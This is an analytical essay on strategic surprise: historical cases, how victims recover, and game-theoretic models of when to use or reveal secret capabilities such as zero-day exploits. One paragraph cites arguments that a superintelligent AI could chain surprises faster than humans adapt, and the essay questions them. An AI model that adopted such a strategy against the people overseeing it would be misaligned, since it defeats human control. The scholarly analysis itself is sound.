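# How long strategic surprise lasts and whether it can be repeated

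## What strategic surprise is and why it might work only once

Surprise attacks have won some of the largest early victories of modern war, but many lost their effect once the other side adapted. Germany's armoured offensive in the west in 1940, Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 each caught a strong opponent unprepared and gained more in the first days than an alert opponent would have allowed. The attackers gained less, or failed, when they kept fighting enemies who had learned what to expect.

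A *strategic surprise* is an attack or capability whose timing, place, method or strength the victim did not prepare for, on a scale that affects the course of a war. An ambush that destroys a patrol is a surprise, but not a strategic one. The *surprise resource* is whatever makes the surprise possible, such as a secret weapon, a broken code, a double agent or a software flaw the developer does not know about.

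War is difficult mainly because the enemy works to undo whatever one attempts. In *Strategy*, Edward Luttwak describes surprise as a suspension, "if only brief, if only partial", of all of this difficulty. Where and while it lasts, fighting becomes "mere administration". Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, gives the extreme case of September 11, 2001, when two five-man teams with box-cutters destroyed the World Trade Center within a few hours because nobody was there to oppose them. He separates this from ordinary military surprise, in which the enemy is present but slow to respond. An attacker who relies on the enemy's absence can reach goals far beyond its ordinary strength, but only until the enemy arrives to oppose it.

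Achieving surprise also weakens the attacker before the fighting starts. Luttwak points out that the unexpected road is usually the worse one, and it wears out men and vehicles. Secrecy hinders planning and rehearsal. In 1980 the planners of the American raid to free diplomats held captive in Iran guarded the secret so strictly that the army, air force and marine units never rehearsed together. They first met in the Iranian desert, with clashing procedures and an unclear chain of command, and the raid failed. Even when surprise succeeds, the attacker may have less strength left for the fighting that follows.

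### Time, place, method and strength

*Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts* (2018), a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, sorts surprises into strategic, technological, doctrinal and diplomatic. Sorting them by what the victim failed to foresee is more useful for working out how long a surprise lasts, because each kind of ignorance ends differently.

The Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, which was both a Sabbath and the holiday of Simchat Torah. According to Wirtz, the units guarding the border were at half strength that day. The timing gave Hamas an advantage it could use only once, because after the first hours Israel knew it was at war and could call its soldiers back.

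An attacker normally reveals the place of an attack by arriving there, but the Allies kept part of the secret even after they landed in Normandy in June 1944. German spies whom the Allies had turned reported that the main force would land in the Pas de Calais, at the shortest crossing of the English Channel. Luttwak notes that after D-Day the Germans took Normandy for a feint and went on expecting the larger landing in the Pas de Calais, which never came.

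A new method can keep working after the victim has seen it, whereas the date of an attack can surprise the victim only until the attack begins. In 1943 German submarines began to fire the Zaunkönig, a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The Allies countered it very quickly, but *The Magnetic Mine*, on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, reports that they still took sixteen days to introduce the Foxer, a noisemaker that ships towed to make the torpedoes explode early.

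Surprise about strength happens when a defender underestimates the attacker's numbers. Days before October 7, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in no more than a few spots; Hamas broke through in about thirty, with some 4,000 raiders. Reports from the field can correct such an error within hours, but the attacker keeps its advantage until the defender's reserves arrive. How long that takes depends more on distance and mobilisation than on cleverness.

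Most large surprises combine these kinds of surprise, which wear off at different speeds. On October 7, people were still dying because there were too few defenders after the date of the attack had stopped being a surprise.

### How a victim recovers

The *adaptation time* of a method is the time from its first use until the victim's response has removed most of its extra effect. A *countermeasure* is a change in equipment, tactics or organisation that reduces the effect of a particular method. After the first use, the victim usually goes through five overlapping steps to reach a working countermeasure.

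Strategic surprise first causes shock, when commanders do not know what is happening and units fight separately with whatever they have. Israel's first response on October 7 was piecemeal, and Wirtz reports that the army apparently had no plan for a large-scale surprise attack. A former Israeli national security adviser explained that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible." Shock lasts longer when the victim has no plan, or when the attack cuts communications or kills the people who give orders. A victim with little territory or few reserves may lose the war at this stage, before it can adapt.

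The next step is diagnosis, which means working out what the attacker did. Survivors, wreckage and captured weapons speed this up, while deception slows it down. In Normandy, German commanders saw the landing but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A method that leaves no visible trace can delay diagnosis for much longer. For example, a government whose codes an enemy is reading may blame its losses on bad luck or traitors for years.

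Once soldiers know roughly how a method works, they improvise countermeasures. The gunner of an early guided antitank missile had to keep the target in view for the whole flight. *An Ode to the Sagger Drill*, published by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), explains that smoke, a moving target or return fire could therefore spoil the shot, and that tank crews needed no new equipment for any of these. But improvisation works only when the method has a weakness that soldiers can exploit with the equipment they already have. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had no such weakness. The Allies understood well enough what it was, but they had practically no defence against one in flight.

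A designed countermeasure takes research, testing and production. The Allies had the Foxer ready so soon because the Americans were building an acoustic torpedo themselves and had already considered how to defeat one. The sixteen days don't include that earlier work, and a navy starting from nothing would have needed longer. The attacker can also prolong this step by changing the weapon. *The Logic of War and Peace* (David Hood, 2020), an Australian air force officer's review of Luttwak's book, summarises the usual course of events, in which a new technology briefly gives an advantage, the enemy counters it, and the first side then looks for a way round the counter.

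The last step is to spread the answer through the whole force, which means factories, manuals and retraining. The obstacles are mostly within the victim's own institutions. Antulio Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that strong strategic traditions and domestic interests hold armies back from sweeping change. Before the 2006 war in Lebanon, the Israeli army had moved its training and purchases towards counterterrorism and low-intensity conflict. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah then fought in a way that required conventional skills, and the army returned to those skills only after the war, when it had assessed what went wrong.

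The Israeli officer Meir Finkel (2011) argues from historical cases in *On Flexibility* that trying to predict the enemy's weapons and doctrines generally does not work. An army does better to prepare for rapid recovery, according to the magazine Israel Defense's summary of his book. Colin Gray (2005), writing from the American side in *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, similarly argues that the enemy controls whether a surprise happens, but the victim largely controls how much harm follows. This is sound advice for an army that can expect to survive the first blow, but less useful to a small country that an invader can cross in a few days.

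### Luttwak's argument that success undoes itself

In a 2002 talk on *Strategy*, Luttwak argued that successful methods in war tend to fade. A business can go on selling more of a good product, he said, but a side that keeps winning in war by the same formula will reach what he calls a culminating point of success and then collapse, because "your very victory evokes reactions". Neutral states begin to fear that they are next and turn against the winner, and the enemies it has beaten find new allies. Likewise, an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat would end up without targets, because armies would give up tanks. Luttwak defines surprise as the time when the other side is not reacting, and the more a surprise achieves, the more reason the other side has to start reacting.

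Luttwak allows for exceptions. The book says that a course of action "cannot persist indefinitely" and tends to turn into its opposite. *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, a reader's notes on the Warbird Forum, records the book's exception for cases where something outweighs the logic of strategy. *China and Strategic Paradox*, in the *Claremont Review of Books*, quotes a later argument about China, in which Luttwak expects a rising power to provoke resistance unless the shift in power passes "the culminating point of resistance". In *Grand Strategy and the Byzantine "Operational Code"*, he writes that opponents too weak to react significantly are "mere objects", against whom a stronger side needs no strategy. A first blow that leaves the victim that weak does not set off the cycle.

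Echevarria rejects the idea of a paradoxical logic. He argues that Luttwak's paradoxes are ordinary trade-offs and risks, which look like a separate logic only to someone who ignores the politics of war. "If you want peace, prepare for war" just means being strong enough to deter an attack. He may well be right, but the fading of surprise does not depend on paradox. The victim of a visible success learns what to fix and has a motive to fix it.

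Another of Echevarria's objections is more serious. He disputes the belief that America's enemies will readily change their way of fighting to avoid its strengths. Change is arguably as hard for them as for the United States, he replies, because it cuts against their traditions and they have to consider their other rivals too. If that is true of opponents in general, they may react slowly or only in part. Luttwak's theory doesn't specify how long a reaction takes. He writes that everything in conflict turns into its opposite "if only it persists long enough", which is almost impossible to refute and of little use to a planner who needs to know whether "long enough" means a fortnight or ten years. Only evidence about particular methods can show how long each is likely to keep working.

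### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say surprise works only once may mean that the method loses its effect, that the victim takes back what the attacker won, or that the attacker can never surprise that victim again. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Territory, destroyed forces or a political result can remain after the method that won them stops working, and such a result is a *lasting gain*. Germany held France for four years after the victory of 1940. Luttwak traces Germany's final defeat to grand strategy, because Hitler had chosen to fight the United States, Russia and the British empire with Italy and Japan as allies. No number of further battlefield victories could have made up for that choice. By the same reasoning, finding a perfect answer to the armoured attack would not by itself have won back Paris.

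Gray observes that there are few historical cases in which a successful strategic surprise led to decisive victory. But he is referring to the outcome of whole wars, and an attacker can gain a province or a better treaty without winning the war outright.

Learning to counter one method of surprise does not protect a victim against the next. Israel suffered a strategic surprise in 1973, studied the failure at length, and suffered another in 2023. Wirtz notes that it had a wealth of good intelligence both times. He explains this partly through the late Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence, who argued that the riskier a plan looks, the less seriously a strong victim takes the warnings, which makes the plan safer for the attacker. Israeli officers had reportedly seen the Hamas invasion plan at least a year before the 2023 attack and dismissed it as unrealistic. CSIS also considers surprise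 highly likely in any future war between great powers, even though past surprises have been studied extensively. But the two attacks on Israel came fifty years apart, long enough for a generation of officers to retire, so they are poor evidence on whether an attacker can surprise the same victim again within a single war, while the victim is still on its guard.

So a method can stop working while the attacker keeps what it won and prepares something different. Some arguments about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human at planning and invention, suppose that it could produce new surprises faster than its victims could adapt to the old ones. That depends on how quickly victims recover, and on whether human planners haven't done this because they lacked ideas.

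## Mathematical models of when to use a secret capability

Using a surprise resource usually puts it at risk. An admiral who keeps using a broken code to find convoys may lead the enemy to change the code, and enemy engineers can take apart a new torpedo that fails to explode. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, argued that anyone with a cracked code, a spy, a double agent or a new weapon faces the same decision about whether to risk it on the current event or keep it for a later one that may matter more.

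According to one account of wartime deception, the British government had warning of the German air raid on Coventry in 1940 and deliberately did not act on it, to avoid revealing that it was reading German ciphers. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this. Whether or not this happened, any government in that position would have to weigh protecting a city against keeping the broken cipher for every later battle in which it might help, and Axelrod wanted a rule for making that choice.

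### Axelrod's dice game

Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, illustrates the problem with a die. Each roll stands for an event, and the number rolled is what the event is worth in dollars. The owner sees the roll and then uses the resource or waits. For this kind of game, Axelrod proved that the best plan is to choose a *threshold*, the smallest stakes at which the owner should use the resource, and keep to it.

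A player who uses the resource on any roll can expect to win $7. Waiting for a two or better raises this to $7.80, and waiting for a three or better raises it to $8.25, the most possible. The expected winnings fall to $8 if the player waits for a four or better and $6 for a five or better. A player who waits for a six can expect to lose $3.

All six figures fit a game with two rules. A player who uses the resource wins the amount on the die, but half the time the resource is destroyed. A player who passes keeps the resource but loses half the amount on the die, much as a commander who declines to act on a secret may suffer a loss that the secret would have prevented. Since half of all uses destroy the resource, the player gets two uses on average, whatever the threshold. A higher threshold makes those uses more valuable, but the player has to pass more often.

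| Lowest roll on which the player uses the resource | Average winnings from two uses | Average cost of passing | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| 2 | $8 | $0.20 | $7.80 |
| 3 | $9 | $0.75 | $8.25 |
| 4 | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| 5 | $11 | $5 | $6 |
| 6 | $12 | $15 | −$3 |

With a threshold of six, the two uses take twelve rolls on average. The ten passes cost more than the two sixes bring in.

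Axelrod points out that these averages ignore the player's dislike of risk and the chance of running out of money while waiting for a good roll. The second omission matters a great deal in war, because a losing country may not survive until the stakes are ideal. It therefore has reason to use its secrets earlier than the averages suggest.

Axelrod concluded from the same reasoning that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A rival who saves its best resources for important events will behave predictably in small disputes. A government that has predicted this rival correctly ten times will then be most confident in the eleventh dispute, which may be important enough for the rival to use a surprise.

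### A formula for the value of a secret

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the model to attacks on computer systems. The resource in these attacks is often a *zero-day* exploit, a working way to use a software flaw that is still unknown to those who could fix it. Such a resource is a *wasting asset*, something that loses value with use or time. Using it may expose the flaw, and somebody may find and fix the flaw while the owner waits.

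Axelrod and Iliev represent each of these risks with a separate probability. *Stealth* (S) is the probability that the resource will still be usable next period if the owner uses it now. *Persistence* (P) is the probability that it will still be usable next period if the owner does not use it now. The term "stealth" is slightly misleading, because stealth can be high even when the victim sees exactly what happened, if the victim is slow to fix the weakness.

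The other symbols are:

- s, the stakes today, which the owner knows
- T, the threshold
- Pr(s ≥ T), the chance that the stakes in any period reach the threshold
- G(T), the average gain on the occasions when the owner uses the resource
- w, the discount rate, which is 0.9 if a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today
- V, the value of owning the resource.

When the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) and keeps a resource worth V next period with probability S. That comes to G(T) + wSV. When the stakes fall short, the owner gains nothing now and keeps the resource with probability P, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

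V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

V appears on both sides. Collecting its terms on the left and dividing gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w (P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the resource in four periods out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, and the resource is worth 3/0.52 = 5.77. This is the best threshold. Setting it slightly too low, at 2, reduces the value only to 5.75, but waiting for a 6 reduces it to 2.94.

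The owner's choice in a single period helps explain the near tie between 2 and 3. Using the resource now gives s + wSV, and holding it gives wPV. Using it is better when s is at least w(P − S)V, which is the expected future value lost by using it. In the worked case this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so stakes of 2 are slightly too low to justify using the resource.

Axelrod and Iliev calculated values for many combinations of persistence and stealth. In the first five rows below, stealth is always half of persistence. In the last three, persistence stays at 0.8 and stealth varies.

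| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

Persistence and stealth both make a resource more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it, while stealth lowers it. A secret with low persistence will probably be useless next year anyway, so the owner loses little by using it on a minor event. If persistence is high, the owner can safely wait. High stealth makes the resource safer to use now, and when stealth equals persistence, using it doesn't make it any less likely to remain usable, so the owner should use it every time.

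The best threshold also depends on how widely the stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev replace the six payoffs with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important events in international affairs are far more important than ordinary ones. In the worked case, this raises the best threshold from the third-lowest payoff to the fourth-lowest. The owner now passes up half of all events instead of a third, because using the resource on an event worth 4 could mean not having it for one worth 32. By contrast, the stakes vary little from day to day for a criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers, who should therefore use the resource at once and for as long as it works.

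### Four cases and what they test

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four episodes, including the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. In another, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and reached 30,000 of its workstations. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Such poor stealth is a reason to wait, but the attackers apparently wanted to show quickly that they could hit back. Axelrod and Iliev infer that the stakes seemed high to Iran. They also consider years of Chinese computer espionage against American companies, which China denies. The spying went on at fairly low stakes although the victims often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China expected its methods to go out of date soon, or to stay hidden from at least some targets.

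The remaining case involves trade rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, stopped shipping these materials, which electronics manufacturers need. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev judge that China wasted a resource with high persistence and low stealth on a small dispute and lost the ability to coerce others in the same way.

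That last judgement was premature, because in 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, in its trade dispute with the United States, and foreign manufacturers ran short. The weakness had been widely known for fifteen years, but mines and refineries are slow and expensive to build. The resource had more stealth, in the model's sense, than Axelrod and Iliev supposed, so using it in 2010 may have been less of a mistake.

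These cases show how to apply the model, but they hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence, stealth and stakes when they already knew what the owner had done. If an early use doesn't seem to fit the model, one can conclude that the stakes must have seemed high or, as with the rare earths, that the owner made a mistake. A proper test would need estimates made before the owner acted.

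### Assumptions about stakes, victims and stocks

In the model, the owner of the capability has no influence on the stakes. This assumption fits a government that waits for a crisis, but not an invader, who decides when the war begins. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that cyberattackers can usually choose when to strike, though a planned ground invasion may determine the timing.

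Within a campaign, the stakes on a given day also depend on the previous day's fighting. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that this would matter over very short intervals, but they leave it out of their model. It can change the kind of rule the owner needs, since Axelrod proved in 1979 that in a broader class of models the best rule need not be a threshold. An owner might sensibly hold back at stakes of 4 in a worsening crisis, because stakes of 6 are likely the next day, but use the same resource at stakes of 3 when the crisis is ending and no better opportunity is expected.

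The model also assumes that the victim does not plan. Axelrod and Iliev recognise that stealth and persistence depend on how capable and watchful the victim is, but they treat both probabilities as fixed. A real victim is likely to be most watchful when it expects trouble, so stealth may be lowest when the stakes are highest. This weakens the case for saving everything for the highest-stakes occasion. Faster defenders would reduce both stealth and persistence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI may speed up defenders more than attackers, because attackers are already fast and defenders have more room to improve, especially in installing fixes widely.

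In later models, the victim also makes decisions. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas, Axelrod and colleagues, 2017) models a victim whose choice depends on whether it can identify the attacker and whether it has a workable way to punish it. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates a network in which attacker and defender both plan. Both sides know how likely each possible exploit is, but only the attacker knows which zero-days it holds. In a test based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against American infrastructure, the strategies the program computed for the two sides tended to beat simple rules of thumb. Unlike the victim in Axelrod and Iliev's model, which can only repair what it has found, this defender can prepare for the whole range of likely exploits before it has seen any of them.

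The formula also values each resource as if it were the owner's only one. An intelligence service with ten ways into a network loses little when it loses one, so it should use each more readily than the formula implies. The service may also benefit from a flaw without using it in an attack. In *Disclose or Exploit?*, Chen, Han and colleagues consider the choice between stockpiling a newly found flaw and telling the vendor, who can then protect the finder's own country along with everyone else.

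Errors in estimating stealth can have little effect on the best threshold. With persistence at 0.8, for example, it stays at 3 for any stealth from 0.1 to 0.4. The stakes are harder to estimate, and Axelrod and Iliev say the greatest need is for a better way to estimate the gains and losses from using a capability, including the political ones.

### Paulson and Griffin's rival model

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin start from that weakness. They object that Axelrod and Iliev never properly define the stakes, and that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting. A planner also can't determine from a threshold on what date to act. Above all, Paulson and Griffin want to count what an attacker loses after discovery, such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany over the alleged tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.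 Axelrod and Iliev do say that an owner should include such losses in G(T), but their formula has no separate term for later losses.

Paulson and Griffin drop the random stakes. They let the gain G and the loss L, a negative number, vary with time, and look for the best deployment date τ. The value of deploying at τ is

V(τ) = (Pw)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [S^(t−τ) E[G(t)] + (1 − S^(t−τ)) E[L(t)]],

where the sum runs over all periods t after τ, and E marks an expected value. The first term is the gain on the day of deployment, if the weapon has lasted until then. In each later period the weapon goes on earning gains if it is still hidden and brings losses if the victim has found it. The chance that it is still hidden, S^(t−τ), falls with every period.

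If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily after deployment, the owner should deploy the weapon at once when the immediate and later gains outweigh the later losses, and never otherwise. The formula's sum ignores the chance that the weapon expires before launch, so it counts gains the owner may never be able to collect. Multiplying the sum by P^τ corrects this without changing the result, because each period of delay then only shrinks the total, whether positive or negative, by the factor Pw.

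This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev's advice for constant stakes, except that it allows for never using the capability. Waiting helps only if a better opportunity may come along. Paulson and Griffin add that using a secret weapon can do its owner more harm than good, however well it works, if the consequences of its discovery are bad enough.

They also simulated gains that move up or down at random, using 10,000 paths of ten steps each, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.2, and found the best deployment date on each path. The best date was typically the last step when the gain moved by 5 at each step, and usually around the first when it moved by 50. They conclude that large swings favour early use.

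But Paulson and Griffin chose each date after seeing the whole path, which no commander can do. The effect also changes direction between their examples. In their version of the Stuxnet case, immediate use is always best when the swings are small, but only about 35 percent of the time when they are larger. So the simulations give no dependable rule about uncertainty. On the rare earths, Paulson and Griffin assume that the gains from waiting would probably have risen, and they agree with Axelrod and Iliev that China acted too soon. Their agreement is weak support because it depends mostly on that assumption.

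### Revealing a secret in peacetime

In all these models, the owner benefits from a secret capability only by using it, but an owner can also benefit by revealing it to a rival. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2020), argues that governments should sometimes do this in a long peacetime competition, although most earlier scholars saw little reason for it. A capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this problem to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any nuclear attack but has not yet told anyone about it.

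These models cover capabilities that depend on a weakness the rival could repair. A new tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may stop working altogether. Whether to reveal such a capability depends on its uniqueness (whether the owner has other ways to do the same job) and on how well the rival can respond.

Their example of a secret worth keeping is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military command in the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources. It promised a large advantage in war, and the Soviet Union could apparently have closed the gaps fairly easily if it had learned of them. At the other extreme, the United States revealed in 1983 that it could listen to Soviet air-defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The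 intercepts were useful but far from unique, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a large and stubborn Soviet service.

The two variables correspond to V and S in w(P − S)V, the value lost by using a capability. A unique capability has a high V because nothing else in the owner's stock can replace it. S is high when a rival responds slowly, since the capability survives being revealed. If the political gain exceeds the value lost, revealing the secret makes sense for the same reason as using it.

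In International Security's 2021 podcast interview *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities*, Austin Long explained how peacetime differs from war and crisis. In a major war, a government will use a secret capability to win. In a crisis, it can reveal the capability to make the rival back down, but the rival may then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Unless the government secures a lasting gain before then, it has given up the secret only for a delay. In a long peacetime competition, it can influence what the rival builds, and the rival can't recover money it has spent on the wrong forces. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of American investment in bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence.

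Axelrod made part of this argument in 1979 and credited it to William R. Harris. If a secret is equally likely to be exposed in any year, and important events are rarer in peace than in war, then the secret is more likely to be exposed before the next important event in peacetime. An owner who expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the secret now, to influence the other side's defence spending and forces. Long's view of war is less convincing, because a war contains many battles of unequal importance, and a government that reads the enemy's ciphers still has to decide which battles are worth the risk of exposing that secret.

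Green and Long's main historical case is the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s this gave the United States a unique warning of Soviet intentions, and American officials guarded the secret closely because they thought the Soviet Union could easily fix the weakness. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy betrayed it. According to Long, the Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of the capability. By the 1980s American officials believed that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet submarines whatever it learned, and admirals spoke much more openly about the capability, including to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

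James Holmes of the US Naval War College, in *Article Review 145* (2020), attributes the Soviet move to improving Western methods, better missiles and a longstanding Soviet preference for defence, so the leak may have mattered less than Long implies. Holmes also objects that a navy can reveal only part of a capability, letting others know that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical details secret. Green and Long had made a similar suggestion in 2017. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes adds that complete secrecy also has a military drawback, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may get little out of it.

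In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long's original article, and Green and Long reply. They debate another danger, the diffusion of technology, which uniqueness and the rival's ability to respond do not fully capture. A rival who cannot defend itself against a capability may still be able to copy it, and so may countries that were never part of the competition. The owner then loses the resource and also has to defend itself against the same method. In Paulson and Griffin's terms, this harm belongs in L, and it could make revealing a secret a mistake even when the rival has no countermeasure.

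### What the models imply about chaining

*Chaining* means following one surprise with a different one before the victim has recovered from the first. Axelrod and Iliev did not model it, but a small change to their formula accounts for replacements. Suppose that whenever the owner loses a resource, there is a chance r of having an equally good one by the next period, and that otherwise the owner never gets another. The gap between persistence and stealth then shrinks from P − S to (1 − r)(P − S). In the worked case, the best threshold falls from 3 with no replacements to 2 when r is 0.5 and 1 when r is 0.9, while the value of the whole supply rises from 5.77 to 9.80 and then to 22.73.

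In these models, then, planners wait because surprises are scarce. A planner who could nearly always invent another surprise would have no reason to save any, and would use them even on minor events. Because planners may wait, a historian who counts only a few surprises in a war cannot tell from the number alone whether the planners had run out of ideas or were saving some.

The first surprise may make the victim more watchful, which also favours chaining, although it makes each later surprise worth less. Suppose the owner has a second resource with persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, and the victim's new vigilance halves both. By Axelrod and Iliev's figures, the resource's value falls from 5.77 to 4.27 and its best threshold falls from 3 to 1, so the owner should now use it at the first opportunity. The owner also had reason to wait longer before the first surprise, knowing it would make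 the second worth less. The result is a long quiet period followed by several surprises close together.

Axelrod and Iliev argue that a growing market in zero-days lowers the persistence of each one, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and sell it to the intended target. Owners then use their exploits sooner, and each exploit is worth less. A planner therefore gains less from producing surprises faster if the target, or anyone willing to help it, is searching for the same secrets just as fast.

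None of this shows that a planner could keep a chain going. The chance of a replacement, r, is an assumption, and the most disputed quantity in the calculation. The calculation also assumes that every new resource is as good as the last, but a victim that has reorganised after one surprise may be better prepared for many others. A victim still in shock may instead fail to notice the second surprise, which would raise its stealth. The formula has no term for either effect, so it cannot show whether one surprise makes the next easier or harder.

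The model also leaves out adaptation time. A resource works fully until the period when it stops working, and its owner permanently keeps whatever it has gained. Real methods often lose effectiveness gradually, and a victim can recover what it lost. A planner deciding how soon to follow one surprise with another needs to know how much of the first one's effect remains after a week or a month, and a single probability that the resource survives until next year does not provide that information.

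## Which sources of surprise can be used again

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, whether a secret survives being used is a matter of chance. In war, the enemy can also work out the secret by watching what its owner does. If convoys keep turning away from waiting submarines, the submarine commanders will eventually look for the reason. How often a secret can be used therefore depends on how much the enemy learns from each use.

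The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this kind of learning in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting repeatedly in Geneva, and neither side knew how many weapons the other held, so the Soviets might learn something about the American arsenal from any American proposal. Aumann told Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it." This is much less true of facts that change than of facts that stay the same.

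### A secret that never changes

In Aumann and Maschler's standard example, a coin toss picks one of two states before play begins, and only one player, here the attacker, sees the result. The state then stays the same for every round. In each round the attacker picks top or bottom while the defender picks left or right. Both see the moves but not the payoffs. The attacker's payoffs, which the defender loses, are:

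| Attacker's move | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can read this as an attacker choosing between two roads, only one of which is passable. The attacker chooses top to take the northern road or bottom to take the southern. The defender chooses left to guard the southern road or right to guard the northern. The attacker gains 1 by taking the passable road while the defender guards the other.

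An attacker who makes full use of the secret takes the passable road in the first round. The defender is guarding the wrong road half the time, so the attacker earns 1/2 on average. But the defender then knows which road is passable and guards it in every later round, so the attacker earns nothing more. An attacker who ignores the secret and picks a road by coin toss earns an average of only 1/4 per round, but continues to earn it in every round.

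The attacker can also favour the passable road without always taking it. If it takes that road with probability x in the first round, it earns x/2, and the defender then assigns probability x to the chosen road being the passable one. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives the value of ignoring the secret as p(1 − p), where p is the probability the defender assigns to state 1. An attacker who favours the passable road in the first round and then ignores the secret therefore earns x(1 − x) in each later round.

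| Chance of taking the passable road in round 1 | Round 1 | Each later round | Total over 3 rounds | Total over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 2.46 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 2.06 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using the secret slightly helps the attacker in a three-round war but not in a ten-round one. An attacker who knows which round will be the last can do even better by ignoring the secret until then and using it fully in that round, which yields a total of 2.75 over ten rounds.

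The game gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because a real defender would notice an attack that got through and would learn from that result as well as from the attacker's choice of road.

### The general theorem

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers any game of this kind with finitely many states and moves. Let u(p) be the value of one round of the non-revealing game, in which neither player knows the state and both give state 1 probability p. As the number of rounds grows, the informed player's average payoff approaches the concave hull of u at p, written cav u(p). The concave hull is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it looks like a string pulled tight over the top of u.

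Where u dips, the informed player can do better by revealing some information in the first round. If its move depends partly on the state, the opponent's belief shifts from p to either p′ or p″. These two beliefs must average out to p, because the opponent knows how the informed player chooses its moves and allows for it. The informed player then reveals nothing more and earns, on average, a payoff on the straight line between u(p′) and u(p″).

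In the two-road game, u has no dip, so hiding is best. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also describe the game with every 1 changed to −1. In that version u is all dip, so the informed player should reveal everything. For example, a general who knows which of two bridges will collapse under tanks can use the sound one every day, because it is no weaker after the enemy finds out.

Sorin (2023) points out in *Aumann and Game Theory* that partial revelation may be better than either of these extremes. The following game is a simple example, with two equally likely states and three moves for the opponent.

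| Informed player's move | State A: left, middle, right | State B: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

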